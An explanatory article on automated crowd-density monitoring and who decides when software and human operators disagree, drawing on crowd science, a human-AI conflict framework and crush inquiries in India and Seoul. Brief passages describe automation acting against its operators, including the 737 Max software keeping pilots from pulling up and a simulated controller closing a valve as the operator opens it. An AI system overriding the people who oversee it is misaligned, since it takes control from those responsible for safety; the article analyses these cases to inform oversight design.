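# Who decides when automated crowd control and human operators disagree

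## What do automated crowd systems decide, and what is left to people?

An automated crowd system is software that measures how many people are in a place and how they move, then either warns somebody or changes something at the site. Police forces, railways, stadium owners and organisers of religious festivals use these systems to prevent crowd crushes, often with security cameras they already own. *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters* (Fruin, 1993) attributes virtually all crush deaths to compressive asphyxia rather than trampling. In compressive asphyxia, the weight or push of other bodies stops a person from breathing. People at the back of a crowd usually don't know this is happening at the front, so they keep walking. An overhead camera connected to a counting program may detect the danger sooner.

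The software and the people in charge will sometimes disagree. An alert may sound when the officer at the screens sees nothing wrong, or the officer may want to close an entrance when the display shows a half-empty square. Whose judgement stands depends first on which decisions the software makes, and it can make fewer than the word "automated" suggests.

### From the camera to the gate

The Magh Mela, a yearly Hindu bathing festival at Prayagraj in northern India, has a fairly typical arrangement. Hindustan Times, in *AI-powered surveillance to bolster security and crowd management in Magh Mela 2027*, describes the police plan for the 52 days from 14 January 2027. More than 450 cameras will send pictures to a control centre day and night. Software will immediately flag overcrowding, while senior police officers will assess each sector of the fairground and the pontoon bridges and can divert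 people onto other routes. Around 10,000 police will manage crowds, traffic and public order on the ground.

The camera is the sensor, and software turns its picture into an estimate of crowd density, the number of people per square metre in a stated area. The standard method, according to Mint's *The Kolkata crush and mechanics of pandal safety*, is a neural network trained to detect heads and shoulders. The software then compares the estimate with a threshold, the density at which the system raises an alert or acts. Somebody chose that threshold beforehand, so every alert depends partly on an earlier human decision. The alert goes to an operator, who watches the system, usually in a control room, but may have no power to give orders. That power belongs to a commander, who may be in another room or another organisation. The commander instructs the staff on the ground, who hold back a queue,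 open a second entrance or turn a street one-way.

These measures, such as metering (letting people through at a limited rate), are much older than the software. In *Crowd dynamics and auditorium management*, Fruin (1984) described how attendants at Madison Square Garden in New York limited the number of people on the escalator landings after a show and could quickly stop the escalators. He cautioned that metering creates a waiting crowd, which needs room away from the bottleneck. Opening a gate can also move the danger somewhere else. At Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989, police opened gates to relieve the pressure outside, and the surge overfilled the enclosed terraces inside. A commander therefore needs to know where the displaced people will end up as well as the density at the gate.

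Fruin wanted auditoriums to designate formally, in writing or on an organisation chart, who may open and close passages, who may make announcements and who may call the emergency services. He had human staff in mind. Software that raises alerts gives the commander another source of information, but it doesn't transfer any authority unless somebody also writes down what the commander must do in response to an alert.

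### Why density matters, and where the figure of five comes from

In a loose crowd each person chooses where to step. Fruin's 1984 scale shows how people lose that choice as density rises. At about 3 square feet per person (3.6 people per square metre), strangers touch involuntarily. Below 2 square feet (above 5.4 people per square metre), dangerous forces may begin to develop. At about 1.5 square feet (roughly 7 people per square metre), the space per person equals the area of a human body, and nobody controls their own movement. Fruin later described a crowd at that density as almost a fluid, with shock waves that can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more.

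The danger mark of 5 people per square metre is the upper limit that the crowd-safety specialist Keith Still gives for standing and viewing areas in *Static crowd density (general)*. He also cites lower British figures of 2 for events in general, 4 for a moving queue and 4.7 for standing areas at sports grounds. A chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Crowd problems and crowd safety*, puts the onset of significant risk at 4 across international guidelines. Observations from the San Fermín festival in Pamplona give some support to the threshold of 4. The review *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reports that hundreds of people there began to swing together in circular paths, with nobody directing them, once density passed about 4.

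Five people per square metre therefore lies between the density at which crowds start to move as one body and the higher density at which individuals lose control. It is a sensible convention, but no physical law requires it. Rules for other settings allow much higher densities. The German fire-protection association, vfdb, notes that traffic law permits 8 standing passengers per square metre on buses, which it considers politically acceptable but impossible to justify scientifically. Programmers still need a number, and *Enhanced Approach Using Reduced SBTFD Features and Modified Individual Behavior Estimation*, which describes a method for predicting crowd conditions from smartphones, uses five in its density formula.

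A density means little, though, without the area over which somebody measured it. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, showed how much this matters with video of the crush of 12 January 2006 at Mina, near Mecca, during the Hajj pilgrimage. Their program extracted more than 30 million pairs of positions and velocities from 45 minutes of film of a patch 20 metres by 14. For each point r they computed a local density:

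ρ(r) = Σⱼ exp(−|rⱼ − r|² / R²) / (πR²)

The local density at a point r gives less weight to pedestrians further from r, and R sets how quickly that weight falls with distance. With R at one metre, local densities rose above 10 people per square metre. As a rule of thumb, the highest local density was twice the average. If 500 people are in an area of 100 square metres, a display that averages over the whole area will show 5 people per square metre, while the density in some corner may be 10. Once the local density passed 6 people per square metre, the flow fell to a third or less, more people came in than went out, and the crowd became more compressed.

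Density was also not the best warning in that film. Smooth walking gave way to stop-and-go waves at about 11:53. At 12:19 the crowd entered a state that Helbing and colleagues named crowd turbulence, in which people were so tightly packed that the mass shoved them about in all directions. The signal that tracked this change was a quantity they called "pressure":

P = ρ · Var(V)

P is density multiplied by the variance of velocity, so it rises when people are close together and moving erratically. Turbulence began when P exceeded 0.02 per second squared, and the accident began when P peaked. The first waves appeared 26 minutes before the turbulence, which is roughly how long a control room would have had to act on them. The exact critical value is much harder to apply elsewhere, because it comes from one disaster at one site and changes with the choice of R. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*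 (2012), an analysis of the Love Parade crush in the German city of Duisburg, also concluded that density alone is often not what kills people. In Duisburg, turbulence was visible around a pole at 16:34 and had spread across almost the full width of a ramp by 16:53.

Mint reports that head-counting becomes less accurate in the same range, at about 4 to 5 people per square metre, because the outlines of individuals blur together. If accuracy does fall as crowds get denser, a head-counting system is weakest close to the density at which it is supposed to raise the alarm. Mint also reports that heavy rain reduces accuracy by more than 65 per cent, but it does not name the research behind that figure.

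People also misjudge crowd density. Still points out that a low camera angle makes a crowd look denser than it is. Staff on the ground judge by other signs. The CPLRF Safety Advisory Group's *Event Crowd Density Descriptor*, an appendix to the handbook for Cambridge's May balls, describes 4 people per square metre as the point where a person has to push others aside to get through. An operator reading a number on a screen and a steward in the crowd are therefore measuring different things, and their reports may differ even when both are honest.

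### Informing, recommending and acting

An advisory system only informs or alerts people, while an acting system directly changes a gate, signal, sign, announcement or admission limit. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use a finer scale. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Its familiar form has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human, but five steps are enough for crowd systems.

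Suppose a station platform is filling up and closing an entrance gate would relieve the crowding. A system that informs shows the crowd density or sounds an alert. A system that recommends also suggests closing the gate. One that acts with consent closes the gate when the operator presses a key. One that acts unless vetoed announces the closure and carries it out after, say, thirty seconds if nobody objects. One that acts alone closes the gate and may or may not notify the staff afterwards. The first two are advisory systems and the other three are acting systems.

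Moving from consent to veto changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is busy with something else, the gate stays open under the consent rule and shuts under the veto rule. Operators are likely to be busiest when crowds are thickest, so the choice of rule may settle more cases than deliberate disagreement does.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000. They separated four stages of work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argued that the level of automation can differ between them. In a crowd system with hundreds of cameras, software can do most of the gathering and analysing, because no team could watch every picture at once. People can still choose the action and carry it out.

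### What the systems of 2026 do

India has several recent examples, some of which followed fatal crushes. Police in Hyderabad introduced their first AI-based crowd system on 2 August 2026 for the Bonalu festival in Secunderabad, and The Siasat Daily reported that it would supplement conventional policing. In Bengaluru, 11 people died outside the M Chinnaswamy cricket stadium during a victory celebration in 2025. Business Today reported before the 2026 season that the stadium had since connected its 500 or more cameras to JARVIS, a product of Staqu Technologies. Officials at Prayagraj began testing generative AI on the camera network of the 2026 festival, according to Hindustan Times' *Magh Mela*. *Railways deploy AI-enabled War Room to manage festive rush at 38 stations* (Thakur, 2026) reported that Indian Railways set up a "war room" covering those stations for the festive rush of November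 2026.

| Deployment | What it measures | Who receives the output | What it does itself | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, Bonalu festival, August 2026 | Crowd movement in real time | Police, at the Mahankali police station | Monitoring; no automatic action reported | The Siasat Daily |
| Bengaluru, cricket stadium, 2026 season | Crowd build-up, queues, running, fights, falls, entry to restricted areas | Ground team, which spreads people across the gates | Raises alerts | Business Today |
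| Prayagraj, Magh Mela 2026 | Numbers of pilgrims and vehicles, fights, suspicious movement; 197 of 400 cameras have AI | Not stated for 2026; senior police officers in the 2027 plan | Raises alerts | Hindustan Times |
| Kolkata, police command centre, 2026 | Local crowd density, from thousands of camera feeds | Police | Raises alerts when density crosses a threshold | Mint |
| Indian Railways, 38 stations, November 2026 | Live video and operational data; the role of the AI is not specified | War room staff | No automatic action reported | Thakur |

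According to these accounts, none of the five systems acts on its own. No report describes software operating a gate, a signal or an announcement. Two further Indian schemes were still plans when the press described them. Mumbai's city corporation approved a pilot for at least five busy sites that would map crowd counts and movement patterns, Acharya reported in *Ahead of Ganeshotsav, BMC approves AI crowd monitoring*. Nashik proposes around 5,500 cameras for the 2027 Kumbh Mela, a far larger bathing festival, according to Sajgure (2026) in *Nashik*.

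Even advisory systems decide without human input which possible events to leave unreported. The software being tested at Prayagraj has two parts. One detects a possible event, such as a fight, and the other either confirms it and raises an alert or rejects it. Based on this description, an operator who relies on alerts would never learn of a rejected event.

Atul Rai, Staqu's chief executive, told Business Today that the Bengaluru system flags a potential emergency only when density spikes unexpectedly and people are running in the same zone, so that a lively celebration does not set it off. That should reduce false alerts. But the people at Mina were not running. They were packed so tightly that the crowd carried them along. The system would have to detect a slow crush like that through its separate alert for crowd build-up, and Rai gave no threshold for that alert. He also described monitoring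 that starts when spectators enter the stadium gates, but the 2025 deaths happened outside.

The published accuracy figures do not help much with such questions. Staqu claims 99 per cent detection accuracy at earlier events, and officials at Prayagraj claim 95 per cent accuracy in tracking. Neither gives the crowd density during the test or the share of dangerous situations the software caught. Helbing and colleagues also reported about 95 per cent for their program, but they said they had calibrated it against manual counts and tested it in field experiments under known conditions. The Indian figures remain unverified because nobody has published a comparable check.

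Five deployments in one country cannot show how common systems that act by themselves are elsewhere. Station gates, pedestrian signals, automatic announcements and timed admission to holy sites are the obvious places for them. In *The Potentials and Limitations of Agent-Based Models for Urban Digital Twins*, Shtaierman, Fontes and Lütge (2025) list devices that could steer a crowd on a computer's command, including movable entrances and barriers, trains that skip a station, and mass messages to phones. They ran their experiments in a simulation of civil unrest, and they warn of the risks to individuals and democratic societies when a surveillance system can trigger such devices by itself.

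Fruin observed that an escalator delivers people at a constant rate whatever the conditions at the far end. In 1964, staff at a Baltimore stadium reversed an escalator but left a one-person-wide gate at what had become its exit. One child died in the pile-up and 60 were injured. An automatic gate that responds to density on only one side would have the same defect.

Road traffic control already uses machines that act under human supervision, although vehicles behave differently from crowds. Ruffino's *The human side of smart cities* describes a small team in Dublin's traffic management centre that uses data from 130 cameras to decide when to override the traffic lights. The lights change automatically unless someone intervenes, whereas in the control rooms of Prayagraj and Kolkata, a person must give an order before an alert changes anything in the street.

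## In what ways can a system and its operators disagree?

A control room can receive contradictory accounts of the same crowd before anyone gives an order. The display may show room to spare while a steward radios that people can no longer lift their arms. The most helpful response depends on exactly how the accounts differ.

Process engineers, who design and run refineries and chemical plants, have a scheme for classifying such disagreements. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines human-AI conflict as a difference between a person and an automated system in how they observe, interpret or act on something. Wen counts anything with a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves something) as AI, so a thermostat would qualify.

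### Three kinds of conflict and four causes

In an observation conflict, the system and its operators have different readings of, for example, crowd density. In an interpretation conflict, they may have the same reading but differ about what it means. In an action conflict, they give different commands.

Wen describes three paths by which a conflict develops. Typically a difference in observation leads to different interpretations and then to different actions. Wen's example is the Boeing 737 Max, where a faulty sensor set off software that pushed the aircraft into a dive and kept the pilots from pulling up by hand. A conflict can also begin with interpretation. The camera's reading and the steward's estimate might both be 4.5 people per square metre, below the software's threshold of 5, but the steward has noticed the crowd swaying as one body and thinks it dangerous. Or a conflict can begin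 with an action, as when an operator presses the wrong key and shuts a gate that the software is holding open. In every case the effects appear in the next readings. A shut gate, for example, changes the density on both sides.

Wen names four causes: sensor faults, cyberattacks, human error and sabotage. All four could occur in crowd control. A video feed may freeze, and the software may keep counting the crowd from ten minutes earlier. A hacker may raise the alert threshold but leave the density display correct. A steward may misjudge the crowd, and an insider may disconnect a camera.

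The basic measure is a subtraction. Let x_A be the system's reading, x_H the person's reading, and x_N the value both would get if nothing had gone wrong. Wen calls the gap the variable of observation difference, or VOD:

VOD = x_A − x_H, where x_A = x_N + f_S + f_C and x_H = x_N + f_H + f_I

The f terms are the errors due to sensor faults (S), cyberattacks (C), human error (H) and sabotage (I). The correct value x_N cancels out:

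VOD = f_S + f_C − f_H − f_I

The camera and the steward can agree and both be wrong. If both read 1.5 too low, for example, the VOD is zero. When their readings differ, the gap doesn't show which of them is wrong.

Wen measures the other two kinds of disagreement in the same way. For interpretation, each side picks one category from a list. Wen codes the chosen category as 1 and the others as 0, then subtracts one side's list of numbers from the other's. For action, Wen subtracts the person's command from the controller's. With several readings or commands, the overall distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

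### A camera, a steward and a gate

Suppose a stadium closes an entrance gate when crowd density reaches 5 people per square metre. A camera over the entrance reads 3.5, but a steward in the crowd estimates 5.5. The gate should stay open if the camera is right and close if the steward is right.

| Kind of conflict | Camera and software | Steward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation (people per square metre) | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2 |
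| Interpretation (safe, dangerous) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Action (1 = open, 0 = closed) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The distance in observation is 2 whether the camera reads 2 too low, the steward judges 2 too high, or each is off by 1. In the last case, the true density is 4.5 and the gate should stay open.

The system and the steward can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Wen's equations assume that both are observing the same quantity, but a correct average over the whole entrance can hide a much denser patch around the steward, as at Mina. None of Wen's four causes would then be present, and a technician would find no fault. The control room should first ask the steward which area the figure of 5.5 refers to.

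The commander also can't judge from the size of the gap whether it matters. Readings of 4.9 and 5.1 are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the threshold for closing the gate, while readings of 5.2 and 7.2 differ by 2 but would both lead to closing it.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Wen goes on to define a risk score, R = P × S, the probability of a conflict multiplied by its severity. For distances below some maximum d_max, the printed formula for the probability is:

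P = BETA.INV(P, α, β)

BETA.INV is a spreadsheet function that converts one number between 0 and 1 into another, along a curve shaped by α and β. The formula has P on both sides and leaves out the distance, so nobody can compute the risk score from it.

This is probably a misprint. In a doctoral thesis from the same year, Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, has the distance in the place where the paper has P:

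P = BETA.INV(d / d_max, α, β)

This version can be computed, but the answer depends heavily on α and β, which Wen assumes rather than estimates from data. If the largest possible gap between camera and steward is 10 people per square metre, d / d_max is 0.2. With α = 20 and β = 1, the values in the thesis's chapter on interpretation, the probability of conflict is 0.92. With α = 1 and β = 10, which Wen uses for a severity curve in another chapter, it would be 0.02. The first pair also makes the formula very sensitive to small distances. In Wen's worked example, a distance of 0.000023 against a maximum of 0.36 gives a probability of 0.62.

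For observation conflicts, the thesis has an earlier formula that is easier to defend. It gives a probability of zero for any gap smaller than one standard deviation (σ, the usual scatter of the readings), and above that the probability rises along the normal curve. The disagreement between the camera and the steward scores 0.86 if σ is 1 person per square metre, but zero if σ is 2. A venue could estimate σ from past events, although a crowd that fills and empties a square has no steady level, unlike the oil in Wen's tank.

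Even a well-estimated figure would not help the commander once the steward has reported 5.5 and the display shows 3.5, because the conflict has already happened. They then need to know how likely it is that people are in danger, given both reports. That depends on how often cameras and stewards are wrong at such densities, and Wen's formulas don't include these error rates.

The severity formula in the paper, S = e^d − 1, has a different fault, which is that the result depends on the units of d. A gap of 2 people per square metre gives a severity of 6.4, but the same gap expressed as about 0.19 people per square foot gives 0.2. Dividing d by a fixed reference value would remove this dependence, but somebody would have to justify the reference. The formula also ignores how crowded the place is. Readings of 0.5 and 2.5 people per square metre get the same score as readings of 3.5 and 5.5, although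 a crowd of 2.5 people per square metre is in little danger. In the thesis, Wen uses a different severity formula for each kind of conflict, so scores for different kinds can't be compared.

### What would settle each kind

The simulated accidents in the thesis are more useful than the scores because they show why a remedy that works for one kind of conflict may fail for another. They all take place in simulated process equipment, with a simple control equation in place of the human operator, so they are not evidence of how people behave.

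In one run, the sensor reading for the level in a tank that separates oil from gas starts to drift upwards, and the controller raises an alarm. The operator checks a separate gauge, sees a normal level and suspects that sand has got into the sensor. Flushing the sensor brings its reading back to normal within 100 seconds. The second, independent measurement is enough to locate the fault. For a crowd, such a measurement could come from a camera at another angle or a hand count inside a marked square.

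In another run, the sensor shows the oil rising while the operator sees it falling, so the controller closes the valve as the operator opens it. After more than seven minutes the valve breaks, and 20 seconds later the tank overflows. The disagreement began as an observation conflict, but the damage came from contrary commands to a single valve. A precedence rule, set in advance to determine whose decision stands in a conflict, would have stopped the contrary commands, but it might have favoured the side with the wrong reading.

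Wen observes that an action conflict can arise only if the controller has at least equal priority with the person, who could otherwise just take over. The systems in Prayagraj and Kolkata issue no commands, so they cannot have this kind of conflict with their operators. Wen's other condition, that both sides' readings already put the variable outside its normal range, suits crowds less well. In the stadium example the camera's reading is normal, so software that held the gate open against the steward would not be in an action conflict, though venue managers should worry about this case most.

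In an interpretation conflict, a second opinion may help if it comes from someone who knows how crowds move at that site. Measuring again won't help if everyone already accepts the figure of 4.5. Wen suggests passing a conflict immediately to a human third party. That person would need to see the pictures, hear the steward's report and answer within minutes.

*A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, a later paper by Wen and Khan (2024), adapts the ways people settle conflicts with one another and again applies them to an oil and gas separator. Wen's thesis lists five such ways: avoiding, competing, compromising, accommodating and collaborating. How well compromise works depends on the kind of conflict. Averaging readings of 3.5 and 5.5 gives 4.5, so the gate stays open and the steward's warning has no effect. A compromise on the action,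 such as admitting people at half the usual rate, would at least slow the build-up.

### Disagreements that the scheme leaves out

People and software can agree on every fact and still choose different actions because they serve different aims. Wen mentions that human and machine goals may differ, but does not include goals in the equations or the four causes. Suppose a railway has set its gate software to keep the queue outside short, while the station commander is more concerned about the platform. The platform holds 4.5 people per square metre, which both the software and the commander classify as uncomfortable but not yet critical. The software keeps the gate open, but the commander wants it shut. A better camera would not settle this, because the density is not in dispute. Somebody with authority over both aims has to rank them beforehand, and whoever sets the threshold at 5 people per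 square metre instead of 4 has already done part of that ranking.

The system and its operators may also be assessing different moments. Human-factors researchers often use Endsley's 1995 model of situation awareness, which Wen reviews. It has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. Wen's observation and interpretation roughly correspond to the first two levels, but Wen's scheme has no separate category for projection.

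A system and its operators can disagree when the system uses the present density of a crowd and the operators consider what it will soon be. Suppose a square of 200 square metres holds 700 people, or 3.5 per square metre, and 60 more arrive each minute than leave. In five minutes it will hold 1,000 people and reach the threshold of 5 per square metre. If staff need six minutes to hold back the queue, the commander should already have given the order, but software that compares only the present density with the threshold will correctly raise no alert. Counting arrivals and departures would resolve much of this disagreement, provided the alert also allows for the time staff need. If the disagreement is about the forecast itself, such as whether another full train is due, the control room needs to check with the railway.

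A silent system is particularly hard to disagree with. Wen's subtraction needs two readings, but an operator who relies on alerts gets no reading while the density stays below the threshold. Silence may mean that the crowd is sparse, that the feed has frozen, or that the software detected something and discarded it, as the software being tested at Prayagraj can. Staff who see danger then have to convince others despite the lack of an alert. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output or silence against other evidence, makes this harder.

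A display that shows the current crowd density and the age of the last picture would let an operator tell a thin crowd from a failed camera. It won't help if the software is working but cannot recognise the danger. For those cases, the venue needs a rule that the commander may act on a steward's report without waiting for an alert.

Wen leaves out conflicts between people, which is reasonable for a study of machines. An account of crowd control has to include them, because an advisory system's output becomes an order only through people. The operator may believe the display, the steward may believe what they see a metre away, and the commander has to choose between them while the organiser objects to stopping the show.

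*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, defines overseers by role rather than as individuals, so one person may fill several roles. In its hospital example, a radiologist overrides a single AI result, and a safety officer looks for patterns across many cases. A committee can limit the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. They could easily disagree, for instance if the radiologist still trusts the tool for patients the committee has excluded.

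People in a crowd control room sometimes disagree because they have seen different things, and sharing the pictures and radio reports may resolve the disagreement. If they have seen the same evidence and still disagree, or if they belong to two city services that need the same street, a rule that "the human decides" does not settle the matter. The steward, the operator and the commander are all human, so the rule has to specify which role decides.

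## What happened when warnings and decisions came apart at real gatherings?

A warning system can fail to protect a crowd in three ways. It may give no warning, because it is broken or doesn't measure the danger. The warning may reach somebody who has no authority to close an entrance or stop a train. Or it may reach somebody who has the authority but not the means, such as enough officers near the crush. Better cameras help only with the first problem and a written rule about who may order a closure helps only with the second, so a commander who has no officers to send needs something else.

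Prayagraj, Kolkata, Puri and Seoul have all had fatal crushes since 2022, and authorities in all four have invested in software to measure crowds. The public record is incomplete, and some of the most important statements come from officials who declined to be named.

### The Maha Kumbh, January 2025

Prayagraj holds the Maha Kumbh Mela every 12 years, and in 2025 the organisers expected more than 400 million people over six weeks. In the early hours of 29 January, one of the main bathing days, a crush killed dozens of pilgrims near the confluence of the Ganges and the Yamuna.

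Ten days earlier Amit Kumar, the police superintendent in charge of the control centre, had explained the alert system to a news agency. According to ThePrint's *No more ‘guesstimates’*, an alert appeared on the screens whenever crowd density at a place rose above a set threshold. Staff passed it on over police radio, and teams on the ground diverted people. The system was advisory, but the operating procedures contained 13 contingency schemes for responding to these alerts. The software also raised alerts for fires and broken barricades.

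It is unclear how much of the site the AI cameras covered. Kumar said there were more than 3,000 cameras, 1,800 of them with AI, but Krishnan (2025), in *India*, put the number with AI at just over 300. On a 4,000-hectare site, that difference could determine whether most of the crowded places had a density reading at all. Neither account gives the threshold or shows whether one of these cameras covered the place where the crush happened.

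The claim that the system worked comes from an anonymous senior administrative official cited in Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025). The official said the cameras had sent timely alerts about crowd surges from every junction, but there were too few police on the ground to stop people from creating a jam. A police officer, also anonymous, said a second crush began across the river while officers were rushing to the first, and that few police were there to control it.

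If both are right, there was a warning at the Kumbh but no means to act on it. But the official did not say when the alerts came. An eyewitness told Krishnan that people were being crushed at around 1.45 a.m. An alert at midnight would have given the commander more than an hour and a half to respond, while an alert at 1.40 would have given about five minutes. And if alerts came "from every junction", the commander could not have told from them which junction most needed the available officers.

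The official's administration had promoted the cameras as a safeguard against crushes, so the official had a reason to defend them. But a shortage of police is unflattering to admit. Kumar, who spoke on the record, was more cautious. He told Context that the AI was still learning and that the police would see after the festival where it had been right or wrong.

Accounts put the number of police at the festival at between 40,000 and 60,000, so any shortage must have been local. A commission found a similar problem when it investigated the 2025 crush outside Bengaluru's cricket stadium, which had no AI system at the time. Hindustan Times reports that only 79 of the 515 personnel assigned to that event were outside the gates, where the crowd was.

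Officers also need somewhere to send people. One pilgrim told Krishnan that the administration had blocked more than 28 of the floating bridges to the river and reserved them for VIPs. If that is true, diverting the crowd would have been difficult no matter how many officers responded to the alerts. The state's chief minister instead blamed pilgrims who tried to climb over police barricades.

The number of deaths is also disputed, which matters because the same administration gave the official count and made the claim about the alerts. The chief minister announced 30 deaths almost 17 hours after the crush, according to PUCL (2025), a report by an Indian civil-liberties organisation. Context reported nearly 40 deaths and Krishnan at least 40. The state has since confirmed 37, according to The Indian Express' *Dispose of ex gratia claims within 30 days of filing*. BBC News' *BBC investigation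 reveals hidden deaths at India festival crush* (2025) reported that officials had paid compensation to the families of more people than they admitted had died. PUCL also cites reports of crushes in three different places. If there were three, the anonymous official's account of one jam describes only part of what happened that night.

A judicial commission was supposed to resolve such questions. The state government appointed three members under Harsh Kumar, a retired High Court judge, who promised to analyse the security-camera footage thoroughly, according to The Siasat Daily's *Judicial panel begins probe into Kumbh stampede; inspects site, meets officials*. Hindustan Times' *Mahakumbh stampede* summarises the terms of reference as covering the causes, the losses, ways to prevent another stampede, and coordination between the festival administration, the district and the health services.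 These terms allow the commission to examine the alerts but do not specifically require it to.

In January 2026 the state told the High Court that it had extended the commission's inquiry because many relatives had come forward late, according to Hindustan Times' *Finalise compensation for Mahakumbh stampede victim within 30 days* (2026). In April 2026 the court still described the commission's findings as pending. More than a year after the crush, no published finding had confirmed or refuted the claim that the alerts were timely.

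### Kolkata, October 2026

During the Durga Puja festival, neighbourhood committees in Kolkata put up temporary pavilions, called pandals, that each house an image of the goddess. Visitors walk from one to the next without tickets or time slots. At about 7.40 pm on 17 October 2026, in heavy rain, a crush at the Chorbagan pandal in north Kolkata killed 19 people and injured 25.

The city's police control centre receives automated density alerts. Asianet Newsable's *Kolkata Stampede* (2026) reports that the chief minister of West Bengal visited the police control room the day after the crush and described live camera feeds that tracked footfall and density around the major pandals. He did not say whether the software had raised an alert for Chorbagan. No published account of the crush establishes whether it did, including the one in Mint that examines the technology's weaknesses. It is also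 unknown whether a camera covered the exit, where the head of the official investigation says the crush happened. The rain may have hidden people's heads from the software, but without the records this is a guess.

There is more evidence about human warnings, though it is contested. Unnamed police officers alleged that the control room had received hourly reports of growing crowds at Chorbagan and other pandals, but that headquarters neither sent reinforcements nor regulated the flow of visitors. National Herald's *Kolkata Police chief under scrutiny after Chorbagan stampede kills 19* reports these allegations and notes that nobody has independently established them. One officer claimed that headquarters had known about design flaws in the entry and exit since 13 October, and that the police had still cleared the pandal to open.

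If these officers are telling the truth, the control room had a warning, and a substantial force remained at headquarters. The police commissioner presumably had the authority to send it. This would be a fourth kind of failure, in which people with the authority and means to respond receive a warning and don't act on it. They may have judged the reports exaggerated or thought another pandal more urgent, or the reports may never have reached the commissioner.

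Hourly reports would have been too slow to catch a surge that began with a sudden downpour, but they could have justified limiting entry earlier in the evening. The authorities had that option. The Indian Express reports that after the deaths, the administration asked several other busy pandals to stop admitting visitors for a while. It had to ask because the organisers ran the entrances. None of the officers said whether the police at Chorbagan could have closed the entrance themselves.

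One warning did reach the crowd, but it was false. NDTV Profit's *Announcement Before Deadly Kolkata Stampede Caught On Video* describes a video in which an announcer tells the people inside to leave and the people outside to keep away because the pandal is collapsing. Those inside hesitated to go out into the rain, while others kept trying to get in. The chief minister later found the structure standing. Police suspect that the announcement caused panic, but they have not established this. Unlike a false alert on a control-room screen, one broadcast over a loudspeaker may lead thousands of people to act before anybody can check it.

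The site was dangerous regardless of what the control room knew. The ordinary exit path was about seven feet wide, and air-conditioning units and food stalls narrowed it further. Families of the victims allege that the emergency gate was locked, according to Hindustan Times' *Kolkata Durga Puja stampede*. Police sources told ETV Bharat that a forensic report found the pandal was over capacity (*Kolkata Durga Puja Stampede*, 2026). With such an exit, an alert a few minutes before the crush might have done little good. Someone would have had to stop admissions well before then.

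A senior officer quoted in Sharma's *Rain, narrow exits, false alert* blamed the organisers, who he said had no clear plan and handled everything verbally. He also admitted that too few police were at the site. The police have an interest in who gets blamed, and so do the anonymous officers who criticise their own commissioner.

The state government has set up a six-member investigation team under a retired judge, Anindita Roy Saraswati, with three months to report from 21 October. The government's order lists control-room logs among the evidence, according to Amar Ujala's *कोलकाता* (2026). The team may be able to answer the question about the alert from these logs, if the software stores its alerts and the team asks for them. The order, as reported, doesn't mention the density software. National Herald's *Kolkata stampede* reports that Roy Saraswati has called three months a very short time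 for such an investigation. The chief minister has already attributed the deaths to human error.

### What an inquiry can find out: Puri, June 2025

An earlier inquiry in Puri, on India's east coast, shows that investigators can establish whether a control centre was working. At about 4 a.m. on 29 June 2025, during the city's chariot festival, two trucks loaded with wood drove into an open space where around 1,500 worshippers had gathered. Three people died in the crush and at least 20 were injured.

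Anu Garg, a senior state official, led the investigation, which drew on testimony from 147 people and produced a report by 31 July. Hindustan Times' *Top cops were absent, AI surveillance failed* describes excerpts from it. The state had approved 275 cameras for the AI-based control centre, but only 123 ever worked. The centre also had no software for measuring crowd density and no live pictures from key places.

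This is the clearest case of a missing warning, because the centre could not produce a density alert. An operator who did not know that the density software was missing might have taken the lack of alerts as a good sign.

However, working software might not have saved the three people. The two most senior officers at the site were absent during the crucial period, so an alert might have reached nobody with the authority to clear the area. Other officers let a loaded truck into a dense crowd, a mistake they could have avoided without a density reading. The inquiry recommended disciplining officers and blacklisting the control centre's operator. It thus treated the missing warning, which a better camera would have fixed, as a separate fault from the missing command.

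### Seoul before and after the Itaewon crush

On 29 October 2022 a crush in a narrow, sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul, killed 159 people. According to transcripts that the South Korean police released a few days later, members of the public had made 11 emergency calls about the crowding, the first at 6.34 p.m., more than three and a half hours before the crush. Officers went out in response to only four. The police, unlike the callers, had the power to close the alley. Officers in Kolkata allege the same kind of failure, but in Itaewon the warnings and their times were recorded.

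Seoul has since changed how it handles both human and automated warnings. For Halloween 2026, police planned to class every emergency call about crowding as "Code 1" (urgent) or higher, according to HeadTopics' *할로윈 서울 홍대·이태원에 인파 13만명 몰려... 경찰 370명 배치*. Call takers no longer have to decide whether crowding counts as an emergency.

The automated alerts began in 2023. 세계일보's *붐벼도 안심"·24시간 관제…서울시 AI 인파관리 본격 가동* describes a drill held that October in an alley of 30 square metres. The city set three levels:

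| Level | People per square metre | People in the alley |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 3 | about 90 |
| Alert | 4 | about 120 |
| Serious | 5 | about 150 |

When the alley reached the caution level, people were repeatedly asked over loudspeakers not to enter it. The newspaper doesn't make clear whether a person or the software started the broadcast. If the software started it without a person, the system was an acting one, unlike the Indian systems.

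Two nights after the drill, eight people were on duty in the control room for Hongdae, another nightlife district. They saw on the live video that the space in front of a karaoke bar looked crowded and radioed for somebody to check. A patrol appeared on the screen at once. The crowd did not reach even the caution level that evening, so the staff had acted on what they saw without waiting for the software. Sending a patrol took little effort and did not require anyone to overrule the software, so it was an easier decision than closing a station on the same evidence would have been.

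For Halloween 2025, the city linked specific measures to the levels. Above the alert level, officials would make the busiest streets of Itaewon one-way and restrict access as needed. At the most severe level, they would consider having trains skip Itaewon station, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul government to implement special safety plan for Halloween crowds* (2025). The words "as needed" and "consider" meant that officials still made the decision after the software reported a level.

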